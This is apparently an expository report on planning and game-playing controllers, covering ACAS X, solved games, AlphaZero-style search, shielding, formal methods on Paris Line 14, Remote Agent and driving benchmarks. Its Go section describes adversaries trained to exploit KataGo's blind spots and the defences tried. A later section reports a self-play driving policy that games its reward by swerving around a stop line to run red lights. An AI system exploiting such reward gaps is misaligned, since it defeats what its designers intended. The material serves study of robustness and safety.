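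Unlike other evidence, a service record comes from real-world use and so includes hazards nobody thought to test. Waymo's 271 million miles are better evidence about injuries than any audit of the company could be. But the record becomes available only after members of the public have taken the risk, and it comes largely from software that Waymo has since replaced. A regulator deciding whether to allow a first deployment has no such record and must rely on process and tests. Once a fleet is large, a well-written safety case should not outweigh the cars' actual performance.

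Decisions are harder when the service record is mixed. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but some kept passing stopped school buses after a reported fix. The UN rules require both low risk and obedience to traffic law, but give no formula for weighing one against the other. An authority facing such a record would have to decide whether a fault that has not yet caused an injury justifies suspending a fleet that is probably preventing injuries.

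## How do planning and game-playing controllers work, and what do they guarantee?

Planning means choosing actions by computing their consequences in a model of the domain. For example, airliners already carry ACAS Xa, a safety system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A computer worked out this advice in advance from a model of how such encounters unfold, so no engineer wrote it by hand. Planning can come with a mathematical guarantee, but some methods guarantee much less than others.

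### Dynamic programming works backwards

Dynamic programming finds the best action for every state. Engineers first list the states s and the actions a. They give each action a cost C(s, a) and a probability T(s′|s, a) of leading to each next state s′. The lowest expected total cost from a state onwards, V(s), then obeys the Bellman equation:

V(s) = minimum over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s′|s, a) × V(s′)]

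The right-hand side needs the values of later states, so the computer starts at the end of the encounter and works back.

Suppose an intruder is one or two steps away, and a collision happens if the vertical separation is zero when it arrives. Separation is measured in whole bands. A collision carries a penalty of 1,000, and an advisory to climb carries a penalty of 1 because needless advisories annoy pilots. The pilot follows an advisory 90% of the time, which adds one band of separation, and otherwise the separation stays the same. Without an advisory, the aircraft drifts up one band with probability 1/4, drifts down one band with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays level. The table shows the expected penalty for each choice.

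| Separation | Wait, one step left | Climb, one step left | Wait, two steps left | Climb, two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bands | 500 | 101 | 51 | 12 |
| 1 band | 250 | 1 | 25.75 | 1.1 |
| 2 bands | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

With two steps left and two bands of separation, waiting has a lower penalty than climbing immediately. The aircraft might drift closer, but the pilot could still climb at the next step. A rule that alerts when the risk passes a threshold does not account for the option of waiting.

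The best action may still be dangerous. With no separation and one step left, climbing leaves a 10% chance of collision. The best action also depends on the penalties engineers choose. If they set the penalty for an advisory at 300 instead of 1, the best choice with one band of separation and one step left would be to wait, despite a 25% chance of collision.

### From an encounter model to ACAS X

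ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems built this way. Each state in its model includes the two aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds, the time until they lose horizontal separation, the last advisory and whether the pilot is following it. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates at random. In a typical version, a pilot who has not yet responded to a climb advisory starts to follow it with probability 1/6 each second, an average delay of six seconds. A computer solves the Bellman equation over a grid of these states and stores the results in a lookup table.

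The aircraft's exact state is never known. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) lists noisy sensors and the varied behaviour of pilots among the main difficulties. ACAS X therefore keeps a set of possible states, each with a weight, and averages the table's costs over them. In the example above, suppose two steps remain, with a 70% probability that the separation is two bands and a 30% probability that it is one. Waiting then has an average cost of 7.9 and climbing about 1.0, so the system should advise a climb even though waiting is better in the likelier state. The older system, TCAS II, uses a single best estimate and many hand-written rules.

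American and European standards bodies finished the standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, in September 2018, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The system gained approval for European airspace in March 2025 and is now replacing TCAS II on commercial aircraft. FlightGlobal calls the approval Europe's first major change to its collision-avoidance equipment rules since 2015. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-354* (2026) put a draft standard for another version, ACAS Xr, out for comment in March. *ACAS X*, from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, describes ACAS Xr as a version for helicopters and urban air mobility.

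The same page describes ACAS X as machine learning and reports billions of hours of virtual test flights. "Planning" is the more accurate term for how engineers produced the table. The distinction matters for certification because reviewers can read the model's assumptions, question the costs and look up the advice for any state in the grid, which they could not do with the neural networks that engineers later trained to imitate the drone version's table.

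Dynamic programming guarantees that its policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) has the lowest expected cost *in the model*, apart from errors caused by the grid. An aircraft's state can fall between grid points, so the system has to interpolate. A finer grid reduces the error, but halving the spacing for six variables makes the table 64 times larger, so the method suits problems with few variables.

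### Solved games have a proof

In a board game, an opponent takes the place of chance. The computer can still work backwards, but it assumes the opponent will make the best reply instead of averaging over all possible replies. If it finishes, it has proved the result of perfect play by both sides.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that checkers is a draw. The game has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They worked backwards to find the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and compressed these results into 237 gigabytes. They also searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached positions with known results.

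The forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions, a tiny fraction of the total. To prove that one player can avoid losing, the computer needs to find only one good move for each of that player's turns, but it must have an answer to every move the opponent could make. If every position offered ten moves, ten turns (five per player) would give 10 billion sequences, but the proof would have to cover only 100,000 of them.

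This result makes checkers *weakly solved*. A program that follows the strategy from the starting position will never lose, whatever its opponent does. The proof does not cover every position, and Schaeffer and colleagues note that it may not show how to win after an opponent's mistake. A *strongly solved* game has a known result for every position that can arise. *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025) achieves this for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. A strong solution would be valuable for a controller because a disturbance can put a vehicle in a state its own policy would never have chosen.

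Othello is the largest of these games, with about 10²⁸ positions. Takizawa (2023) weakly solved it in *Othello is Solved*, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Chess is far from solved, and tables of perfect play exist only for positions with up to seven pieces.

### Tree search looks ahead

When a table or a full proof is out of reach, a program can plan from the current state alone. Monte Carlo tree search does this by building a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind developed for Go, chess and shogi, combines the search with a neural network. Each addition to the tree, called a *visit*, has three steps:

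1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves until the path reaches a position that is not in the tree.
2. Add that position. The network estimates who will win from it and how likely each next move is to be good.
3. Use the estimated result to update the average for every move on the path.

At each position on the path, the program takes the move with the highest value of

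Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average result found so far for the player to move, from 0 (loss) to 1 (win). P is the network's initial probability for the move, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P but few visits. Here is an example after 100 visits, with c = 1.

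| Move | Average result | Network's probability | Visits | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 19 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

The search visits A next. As A's visit count rises, its bonus shrinks and C's grows, so the search will soon try C again. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

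The search can miss a strong reply if the network gives it a low probability. Suppose the network gives the opponent's winning reply a probability of 0.001, while the other replies have an average result of 0.6. If untried moves start with an average of zero, the program will not try the winning reply until √N(s) reaches about 600, or 360,000 visits to that position. Programs differ in how they score untried moves, but the problem is general. With unlimited time the search would try every move, but a search of fixed length does not limit how bad the chosen move might be.

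### Self-play trains the network

AlphaZero's network learns by self-play, in which copies of the program play one another. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a)

for the positions in that game. Here v is the result the network predicted and z is the actual result. If it predicted 0.8 and the player lost, the first term is 0.64. In the second term, p(a) is the network's probability for each move and π(a) is the share of visits that the search gave it. Reducing this term makes the network's first guess more like the outcome of a long search. The next search then starts from a better guess, and the cycle repeats for millions of games.

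Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real training stops long before it converges, and it concentrates on positions that arise from the program's own style of play.

In solved games, we can measure how far a program falls short of perfect play. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and compared it with a perfect solver. The program chose a best move 78.5% of the time, but it made at least one mistake in every one of its 60 games. On positions reached through random moves, it chose a best move only 59% of the time. The solver ranks quicker wins higher, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win, but the program also gave away winning positions.

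Kong and colleagues then used the solver's answers in training. The share of best moves rose to 84.9%, but there was still no perfect game. The same change worked much better in Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a board. On one board size, all 60 games became perfect, and on another, 34 did. These were modest research programs, and a larger training run would probably improve the results, but the researchers learned how often the programs went wrong only by comparing them with the solver.

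### Go: perfect rules, exploitable programs

Go is a good test of tree search and self-play because its rules are completely known, so a program's model of the game has no errors. Go programs also play extremely well on average. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the program KataGo by two games to one, but only with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* quotes Shin as saying beforehand that winning an even game was "currently impossible".

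Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, nevertheless trained programs that reliably beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on the adversary's own moves, so it learned to exploit that opponent rather than to play well. The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, but a hand-written rule was enough to defend KataGo against it completely.

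The team then trained a second adversary against the protected version. This adversary exploited a different weakness, KataGo's misjudgement of large ring-shaped groups of stones. It won most games against the ordinary KataGo, even when KataGo searched for a very long time.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

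KataGo is already far stronger than any human at 4,096 visits. More search clearly helped, but the drop from 82% to 72% could be chance, since the last two rows cover only 50 games each. At 10 million visits, a move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary loses to amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so a single scale of playing strength cannot rank them consistently. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning also gave no useful warning of its defeats. The estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before KataGo lost the decisive group.

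KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games from positions that showed the weakness. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after the adversary was trained further, it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The defences were later versions of KataGo with more adversarial training, a version that went through nine rounds of attack and defence, and a new program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network.

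| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with special training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo with further special training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program built on a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI. The defences made attacks harder. Another new adversary beat the program that had gone through nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. None of the defences reliably stopped new adversaries, though, and one of these adversaries found a weakness unrelated to ring-shaped groups.

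The transformer result matters because KataGo's developer had suspected that the program's type of network, which processes local patterns, was the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) mixed the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games of the original attack, this cut the attack's estimated success from 70% to 24%. But Tseng's team had already found that a fixed attack is easy to defend against, so a convincing test would require training a new adversary against the mixed network.

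A controller with a similar blind spot might run for years without trouble, because weather and machinery do not search for its weaknesses as these adversaries do. Players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang's team knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Without a deliberate search, the blind spot is less likely to cause an accident, but a good service record is also weak evidence that the controller has no blind spot.

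### Small model errors add up

Go programs fail even with a perfect model. Controllers for vehicles and plants also have to cope with a model that is slightly wrong.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer note in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that earlier work optimised collision avoidance advice for pilots who always respond as instructed, and that safety can suffer when real pilots do not. In the earlier example, with no separation and two steps left, waiting looks best if the model assumes that pilots always obey, because the aircraft might drift apart and a climb at the last step would certainly work. The calculated collision risk is then zero. If pilots obey only 90% of the time, the real risk of following this advice is 5%, compared with 1% for advising a climb at once.

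A simple bound shows how much damage model errors can do. The *total variation distance* between two sets of probabilities is the largest difference in the probability they assign to the same event. Suppose that, for every state and action, this distance between the model and reality is at most ε.

Now imagine running the real system and the model side by side, from the same state and with the same policy. At each step, the two sets of probabilities overlap by at least 1 − ε, so we can pair the outcomes in such a way that the real system and the model move to the same next state with at least that probability. The chance that they separate at any given step is therefore at most ε, and the chance that they separate at some point in H steps is at most Hε. Until they separate, their histories are identical, so one can fail without the other only if they have separated. It follows that

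|real chance of failure − computed chance of failure| ≤ Hε

At one step per second, ten minutes is 600 steps. If ε is 0.0001, the bound is 600 × 0.0001, or 6%. A computed risk of one in a billion then guarantees only that the real risk is at most about 6%.

The bound is usually pessimistic because most departures from the model are harmless, but it can be nearly exact. For example, if the model omits a fault that happens with probability 0.0001 per step and always causes a crash, the chance of a crash in 600 steps is 5.8%.

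The computer chooses the policy with the lowest computed risk, so model error also affects its choice. The computed risk may be too low by up to Hε for the chosen policy and too high by up to Hε for the truly best one. The chosen policy's real risk could therefore be up to 2Hε, or 12 percentage points, higher than the best achievable.

To keep the error below one in a billion with this bound, ε would have to be below about 1.7 × 10⁻¹², far too small to confirm with any practical amount of testing. Engineers can partly avoid this problem by making the model pessimistic, for example by assuming slower pilots and weaker brakes than they expect. The computed risk may then exceed the real one, but the model still has to include every important hazard.

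### Making a policy easier to check

Engineers can *distil* a neural policy into a simpler form. If there are few variables, they can run the network at every point on a grid and store its actions in a table. Otherwise, they can record its actions in many states and fit a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. In the collision-avoidance example, the tree needs only one question, which is whether the separation is less than two bands. The action is to climb if it is and to wait if it isn't.

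A checker can go through a decision tree branch by branch, because each branch covers a defined set of states and gives one action. In 2018 Osbert Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree from a policy for a toy game based on Pong, and proved that the tree never loses. EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization* describes a method, presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, for turning neural policies that plan routes for several vehicles into decision trees. The article argues that such trees are easier to verify but gives no figures.

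A tree rarely copies a network perfectly. If it disagrees with the network at 1% of steps, it will choose a different action about six times in 600 steps, and each difference can lead the vehicle into states that were rare in the recorded data. Engineers can reduce this problem by letting the tree control a simulated vehicle, recording what the network would have done in the states it reaches, and fitting the tree again. Any proof applies only to the tree, so engineers must install the tree rather than the network. A tree may also be too large for a person to read, even if a computer can still check it.

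*Shielding* leaves the network in place and blocks its unsafe actions. Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described the method for reinforcement learning in 2018. It is a form of run-time assurance in which a computer works out the permitted actions before the system enters service:

1. Start with every state that is not itself a failure.
2. Remove any state in which every action could lead outside the set after some possible disturbance.
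3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.
4. In each remaining state, permit only actions that keep the system in the set whatever the disturbance.

Suppose a taxiway has seven strips, numbered −3 to 3. At each step, an aircraft goes straight or moves one strip left or right, and a gust can then push it one strip either way. In strips −3 and 3, the shield permits only a move towards the centre. In strips −2 and 2 it also permits going straight, and in strips −1 to 1 it permits every move. An aircraft that starts on the taxiway will therefore stay on it, whatever the network outputs.

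Computing the shield doesn't require the probabilities of gusts, so errors in those probabilities can't invalidate the proof, but omitting a possible disturbance can. If a gust can push the aircraft two strips, step 2 removes the outer strips, then the next pair, and finally the centre, so no shield exists. The calculation also has to cover every state, which limits it to problems small enough for dynamic programming or to simplified versions of larger ones.

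## Do planning and game-playing methods suffice in closed, well-specified domains?

Engineers could compute a shield for the seven-strip taxiway because they could list every position, move and gust in advance. The strongest claim for planning, generalised from such cases, is that wherever people can list the states, actions, disturbances and goals, a controller that plans over an explicit model performs well enough and comes with better evidence of safety than a network trained on broad data. Planning doesn't have to perform best, because a metro that runs ten seconds late but has a proof against collisions is a better choice than a faster one without a proof.

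The claim needs five conditions.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Accurate dynamics | The real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones |
| Observable state | The controller plans from a position where the vehicle isn't |
| Bounded disturbances | A gust pushes the aircraft two strips when the model allows one |
| Complete objective | The controller exploits something that engineers forgot to penalise |
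| Guarded boundary | Something missing from the model, such as a person on the track, gets in |

A controller can be unsafe even in a domain that meets all these conditions. Go meets them almost perfectly, yet the best Go programs still had weaknesses that an adversary could exploit. The conditions make strong evidence possible, but someone still has to produce that evidence for each controller.

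### Driverless metros

Paris Line 14 has run without drivers since it opened in October 1998. Its trains have their own tunnels, and platform doors keep passengers off the track. The safety software therefore needs little more than the trains' positions and speeds, the track layout and a braking rate that every train can achieve. It uses these to keep enough clear track ahead of each train for it to stop.

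Engineers wrote this software with the B method, in which they first use logic and set theory to state what a program must do. For example, they might require that the track sections reserved for one train never overlap with those reserved for another. They then rewrite the specification in a simpler form of the language that has no sets (Leuschel, 2024, *Programming in B*), and a tool translates that version into ordinary code. Engineers prove along the way that each version meets the requirements of the one before, which provides the link from requirement to code that neural networks lack.

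According to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020), the Line 14 software required more than 110,000 lines of B models, which produced 86,000 lines of code. Nobody had detected a bug in the code after the proof was finished, either in testing or in more than 20 years of service. The proof shows only that the code matches the specification, so the system still relies on the doors to keep people off the track. Siemens has since adapted the Line 14 product for other metros, and Leuschel reports that around 100 lines use an Alstom system whose developers also generate code with B.

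The metro is strong evidence that a closed domain can do without learned components. It is weaker evidence for planning methods, because its software does little more than calculate stopping distances, and conventional control is enough for a domain this simple.

### Garmin Autoland

Garmin Autoland lands a light aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can activate it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot stops interacting with the controls. It then picks an airport, calculates a route around terrain and bad weather, communicates with air traffic control and lands. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* reports that the system gained its first certification in May 2020 and is now available on more than 15 models.

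Autoland is almost certainly conventional software, since it had been in service for years when AOPA reported in autumn 2025 that no regulator had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Its tasks also don't require machine learning. Satellite navigation gives the aircraft's position and a database gives the runways, so the system never has to recognise a runway in an image. The hypothetical camera system that steers for incapacitated pilots would be useful mainly where this information is missing or wrong.

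Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet over Colorado. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that the aircraft's emergency descent mode engaged. The pilot lost contact with air traffic control, according to the FAA statement in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Autoland then landed the aircraft safely near Denver.

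Autoland's automated messages wrongly announced that the pilot was incapacitated. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* explains that both pilots were conscious and had chosen to let the system continue. Autoland can detect that nobody has touched the controls, but not why. The mistake did no harm here because landing was a sensible response either way.

This was still the only recorded emergency use in October 2026, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One success in one attempt shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 5% of the time. Confidence in Autoland therefore has to come from its development and certification tests. The system also depends on air traffic controllers to keep part of its domain closed by moving other aircraft out of its way.

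### Remote Agent

In May 1999 a planning program called Remote Agent took control of NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Its planner turned mission goals into a schedule of tasks, its Executive carried out the schedule, and a third part diagnosed faults. After about 20 hours, with 70% of the experiment's objectives met, the Executive stopped responding because two of its tasks were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send.

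Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of error two years earlier in another part of the Executive, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A monitoring task checked whether anything had changed on the spacecraft and went to sleep if nothing had. If a change arrived after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it. The remedy was to stop other tasks from running between the check and the sleep.

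Havelund's team found that error with a model checker, a program that explores every possible order of events in a simplified version of the software. Reducing 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks. Checking all the states then took at most 20 seconds per version of the model, and the team found five errors in total.

Ordinary testing missed the error that occurred in flight. The error didn't appear in over 300 hours of testing on the flight testbed, and a team member told the trade journalist McHale that it never appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground. By the rule of three, 300 hours without the error support only a claim of less than one failure per 100 hours. That claim also assumes that flight resembles the tests, but Havelund and colleagues report that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the deadlock occurred.

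The error was in the timing of the program that carried out the plan, not in the planner's decisions. The planner's model described the spacecraft rather than that program, so an explicit model of the domain does not remove the need to verify the software around it. Because Remote Agent was an experiment, NASA had not held it to the testing standards for flight software. NASA had arranged for a single command to switch it off. The team worked around the problem and completed the remaining objectives that Friday.

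### Fusion plasma

A tokamak is a machine that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so a controller must constantly adjust the currents in the magnetic coils. The domain is fairly closed, because the machine is fixed and engineers can simulate much of its physics. Researchers have nevertheless trained neural networks to control the plasma.

Conventional controllers work out the plasma's shape from magnetic measurements, then correct it. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes a network that turns raw measurements directly into coil commands. It learned in a simulator, and the researchers fitted it into the existing control system of DIII-D, an American tokamak. A demonstration on the machine appeared in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape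 control via neural network emulators* (2026) demonstrates networks that stand in for slower calculations on Britain's MAST Upgrade tokamak, and *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to control the plasma's height.

These networks show that a closed domain can still be too fast or too complicated for a controller to work everything out in real time. They do not show that broad learning beats planning in such a domain, because their training relies on an explicit model of the physics. That makes them closer to the ACAS Xu networks, which made a planned solution small enough to install.

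Tokamaks normally have separate protection systems that end an experiment when coil currents or other quantities reach set limits. A bad command usually means losing a few seconds of plasma, although a sudden loss can damage the machine. Successful experiments with such protection are weak evidence of how often the network alone would fail.

### A simple planner for city driving

City driving fails most of the five conditions. Other drivers' intentions are hidden, the list of possible disturbances has no obvious end, and anyone can step into the road. But researchers can close the domain artificially by giving the software a detailed map and perfect knowledge of every nearby road user, which would let them test how well planning makes the remaining decisions.

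The best-known test is nuPlan, a benchmark built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds, and the planner receives a score from 0 to 100 for safety, progress, comfort and obeying the rules. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, began with a formula more than 20 years old, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). It sets a car's acceleration to

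*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

where *a* is the highest acceleration, *v* the speed, *v*₀ the target speed, *s* the gap to the car in front, *s*\* the desired gap and δ a constant. Take *a* = 1 m/s², a speed of 10 m/s, a target of 15 m/s, a desired gap of 20 metres and δ = 4. With a gap of 40 metres the car accelerates at 0.55 m/s². At 20 metres it slows gently, at 0.2 m/s², and at 10 metres it brakes at 3.2 m/s².

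The team then built a planner, PDM-Closed, around this formula:

1. Find the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. Assume that every other road user keeps the same speed and direction.
3. Use IDM to generate 15 candidate paths, from five target speeds and three sideways positions.
4. Simulate each path for four seconds and score it.
5. Follow the best path, but brake hard if it would lead to a collision within two seconds.

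In traffic that reacted to the car, PDM-Closed scored 92, plain IDM scored 77, and the best learned planner scored 72. The learned planners were trained to imitate human drivers, and many predicted a human's path much better than PDM-Closed did. But when one of them controls the car, a small error puts the car in a position that no human driver in the data was in, so the next prediction is worse, and the car may drift off the road.

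The test favoured PDM-Closed in some ways. The planner's internal scoring closely resembled the benchmark's, and the test never required a lane change, which it could not make. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's results, adds that the simulated traffic follows a version of IDM, which may give IDM-based planners such as PDM-Closed an unfair advantage. The simulated traffic can't fully explain PDM-Closed's performance, because it scored 93 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

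### Self-play overtakes the rules

Apple researchers Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) showed in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that a learned policy could do better without imitating anyone. They simulated thousands of copies of a small town, each with up to 150 road users. One network controlled all the road users, and the researchers varied the rewards so that some drove cautiously and a few drove against the traffic. The policies drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, almost four times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million kilometres, that would cost under $8,000.

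The resulting policy, Gigaflow, scored 93.8 on nuPlan. In a separate long simulation, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. This figure is not comparable to the American average of about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, because all the other cars in the simulation used the same network with settings that put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random disturbances.

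Two companies reported better scores in 2026. Applied Intuition's *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy trained by self-play. Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (2026) describes a policy, DriveRL, trained mainly among rule-based and recorded road users. The table gives scores in reactive traffic. InterPlan alters nuPlan scenes to include rarer situations, such as accident sites and jaywalkers.

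| Planner | Method | Standard nuPlan set | Hard nuPlan set | InterPlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | Rule | 77.3 | 62.3 | 31 |
| PDM-Closed | Planning with 15 paths | 92.1 | 75.2 | 42 |
| SPDM | Planning with 60 paths | 91.6 | – | 63.7 |
| Gigaflow | Self-play | 93.8 | – | – |
| TerraZero | Self-play | 94.2 | – | 70.9 |
| DriveRL | Reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 89.2 | – |

The 2023 result therefore no longer supports the view that simple planning makes the best driving decisions. Learned policies and simple planning perform similarly on ordinary scenes, but learned policies perform clearly better on hard and unusual ones. Planning improves considerably in unusual situations when it has more candidate paths. With 15 paths, SPDM, an extension of PDM-Closed, scored only 42 on InterPlan.

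The new results still favour game-playing methods over imitation, since none of the three learned policies in the table copied human drivers. Combining learning with look-ahead also helps slightly. *DriveZero* reports that when DriveRL compared 64 possible actions by simulating a few steps ahead, its average score across six tests rose from 93.0 to 93.6.

None of these scores comes close to establishing a safe failure rate. The standard set has 1,118 scenarios, totaling less than five hours of driving. A planner with no collisions would have shown only that it crashes in fewer than about 0.3% of such scenarios. The benchmark's flaws also limit how well a planner can score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attributed all 15 of Gigaflow's collisions to invalid starting positions, sensor noise or other simulated road users, such as pedestrians who walked into the car.

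### When the rules have a gap

Self-play moves the difficulty from writing a driving policy to writing the simulator and the reward. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a system like Gigaflow for the Estonian city of Tartu. They penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light. But the line covered only the lanes entering a junction, so some cars swerved into the oncoming lane, went around it and ran the red light without a penalty.

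The team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by one of its policies in CARLA, a separate driving simulator. About 16% involved this trick. Most of the others occurred because CARLA, unlike the team's simulator, also counts a violation when a car has crossed the line on green but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. A traffic rule that looks complete in words can be coded in two reasonable ways, and a policy that obeys one version may break the other.

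The dynamics also caused trouble. The team made each car's steering and acceleration up to 10% stronger or weaker than commanded, without telling the policy by how much. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Training with a range of dynamics is sensible when the true values are uncertain, but engineers have to choose a range wide enough to include the real car's dynamics.

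The Tartu policies scored about 30 out of 100 on one set of CARLA routes, while Gigaflow scored 93. The Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less training, so the gap doesn't show that self-play is unreliable in general. The red-light trick is more informative, because a larger network might have found it sooner.

A complete list of traffic rules would still leave out conventions, such as who goes first when two cars meet in a narrow street. A policy trained only with copies of itself can learn a convention that people don't share. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues therefore added a small amount of human driving data to self-play in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

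### Must perception still be learned?

A more modest claim is that planning or self-play can make the decisions while a learned component interprets the camera images. Most of the driving evidence above fits this claim, because the policies received the positions and speeds of other road users instead of images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) notes that earlier self-play research on driving used only such data, and it trains a policy from simplified images.

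Xiaomi's work gives some idea of how much performance drops when a driving system has to rely on cameras. The company trained a camera-based network to imitate DriveRL. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores short planned paths, DriveRL scored 95.8 with perfect information and the camera network scored 94.8. On HUGSIM, a harder test in which the car's actions change the images it receives next, an improved version of the camera network completed only 54.5% of the route on average, though its overall score was still the best reported. DriveRL was not tested on HUGSIM with perfect information, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall came from perception.

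Xiaomi also ran DriveRL on a small fleet in real traffic, with separate software to detect objects and build the map. This shows that dividing the work this way can succeed on a crowded street, but the company gave no failure rate.

Dividing the system this way makes the decisions easier to check, but the planner still depends on the accuracy of the information it receives. In Tempe, even a perfect planner would have failed if the tracking software had shown the woman as stationary beside the car's lane. Planners also have to predict movement. When Dauner and colleagues removed the forecasts from PDM-Closed, its score fell from 92 to 86, and those forecasts only extended everyone's current motion. Predicting that a child will run after a ball requires much more knowledge, which nobody has written down as an equation.

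### Closing the domain

Another answer, as on Line 14, is to change the surroundings until the five conditions hold. Platform doors are much easier to verify than a network that predicts whether a passenger will fall. Fences and locked gates can serve a similar purpose in warehouses, mines and container ports, so planning is a strong option there.

The cost depends on how much boundary must be guarded. Line 14 is about 28 kilometres long and needs doors at 21 stations. The map of Tartu, a mid-sized city, contains 436 kilometres of drivable lanes, according to Sisask and colleagues, and people must be able to cross most of those roads. Fencing them would make driving safer to automate, but it would also make the city much worse to live in.

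Robotaxi companies partially close the domain by keeping their cars to mapped areas. This limits which roads the cars use but not what happens on them. Waymo's cars have encountered floods, a power cut and holiday crowds inside their service areas. A partial boundary therefore does not justify as much confidence as a metro's tunnel and doors do.

### Exceptions that nobody listed

The main argument for broad learned models is that a specification will always miss something that happens on open roads. A model trained on a wide range of text and images may have learned that water over a road can be deep, even if no engineer wrote a rule about it. The argument is plausible and addresses a real weakness of planning, but the driving benchmarks provide little direct evidence for it.

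InterPlan comes closest. Planners that combined a language model with PDM-Closed scored between 40 and 53, compared with 42 for PDM-Closed alone and 70.9 for TerraZero's much smaller network. The language models were GPT-3.5 and early versions of Llama, which are far weaker than today's, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

Wu and colleagues trained TerraZero among simulated construction zones, crashed vehicles and jaywalking pedestrians, and InterPlan tests the same kinds of scene. The policy did well on exceptions that engineers had thought of, which is not evidence that it can handle unlisted ones. A better test would use hazards that an independent team chose and kept secret from the developers until training ended.

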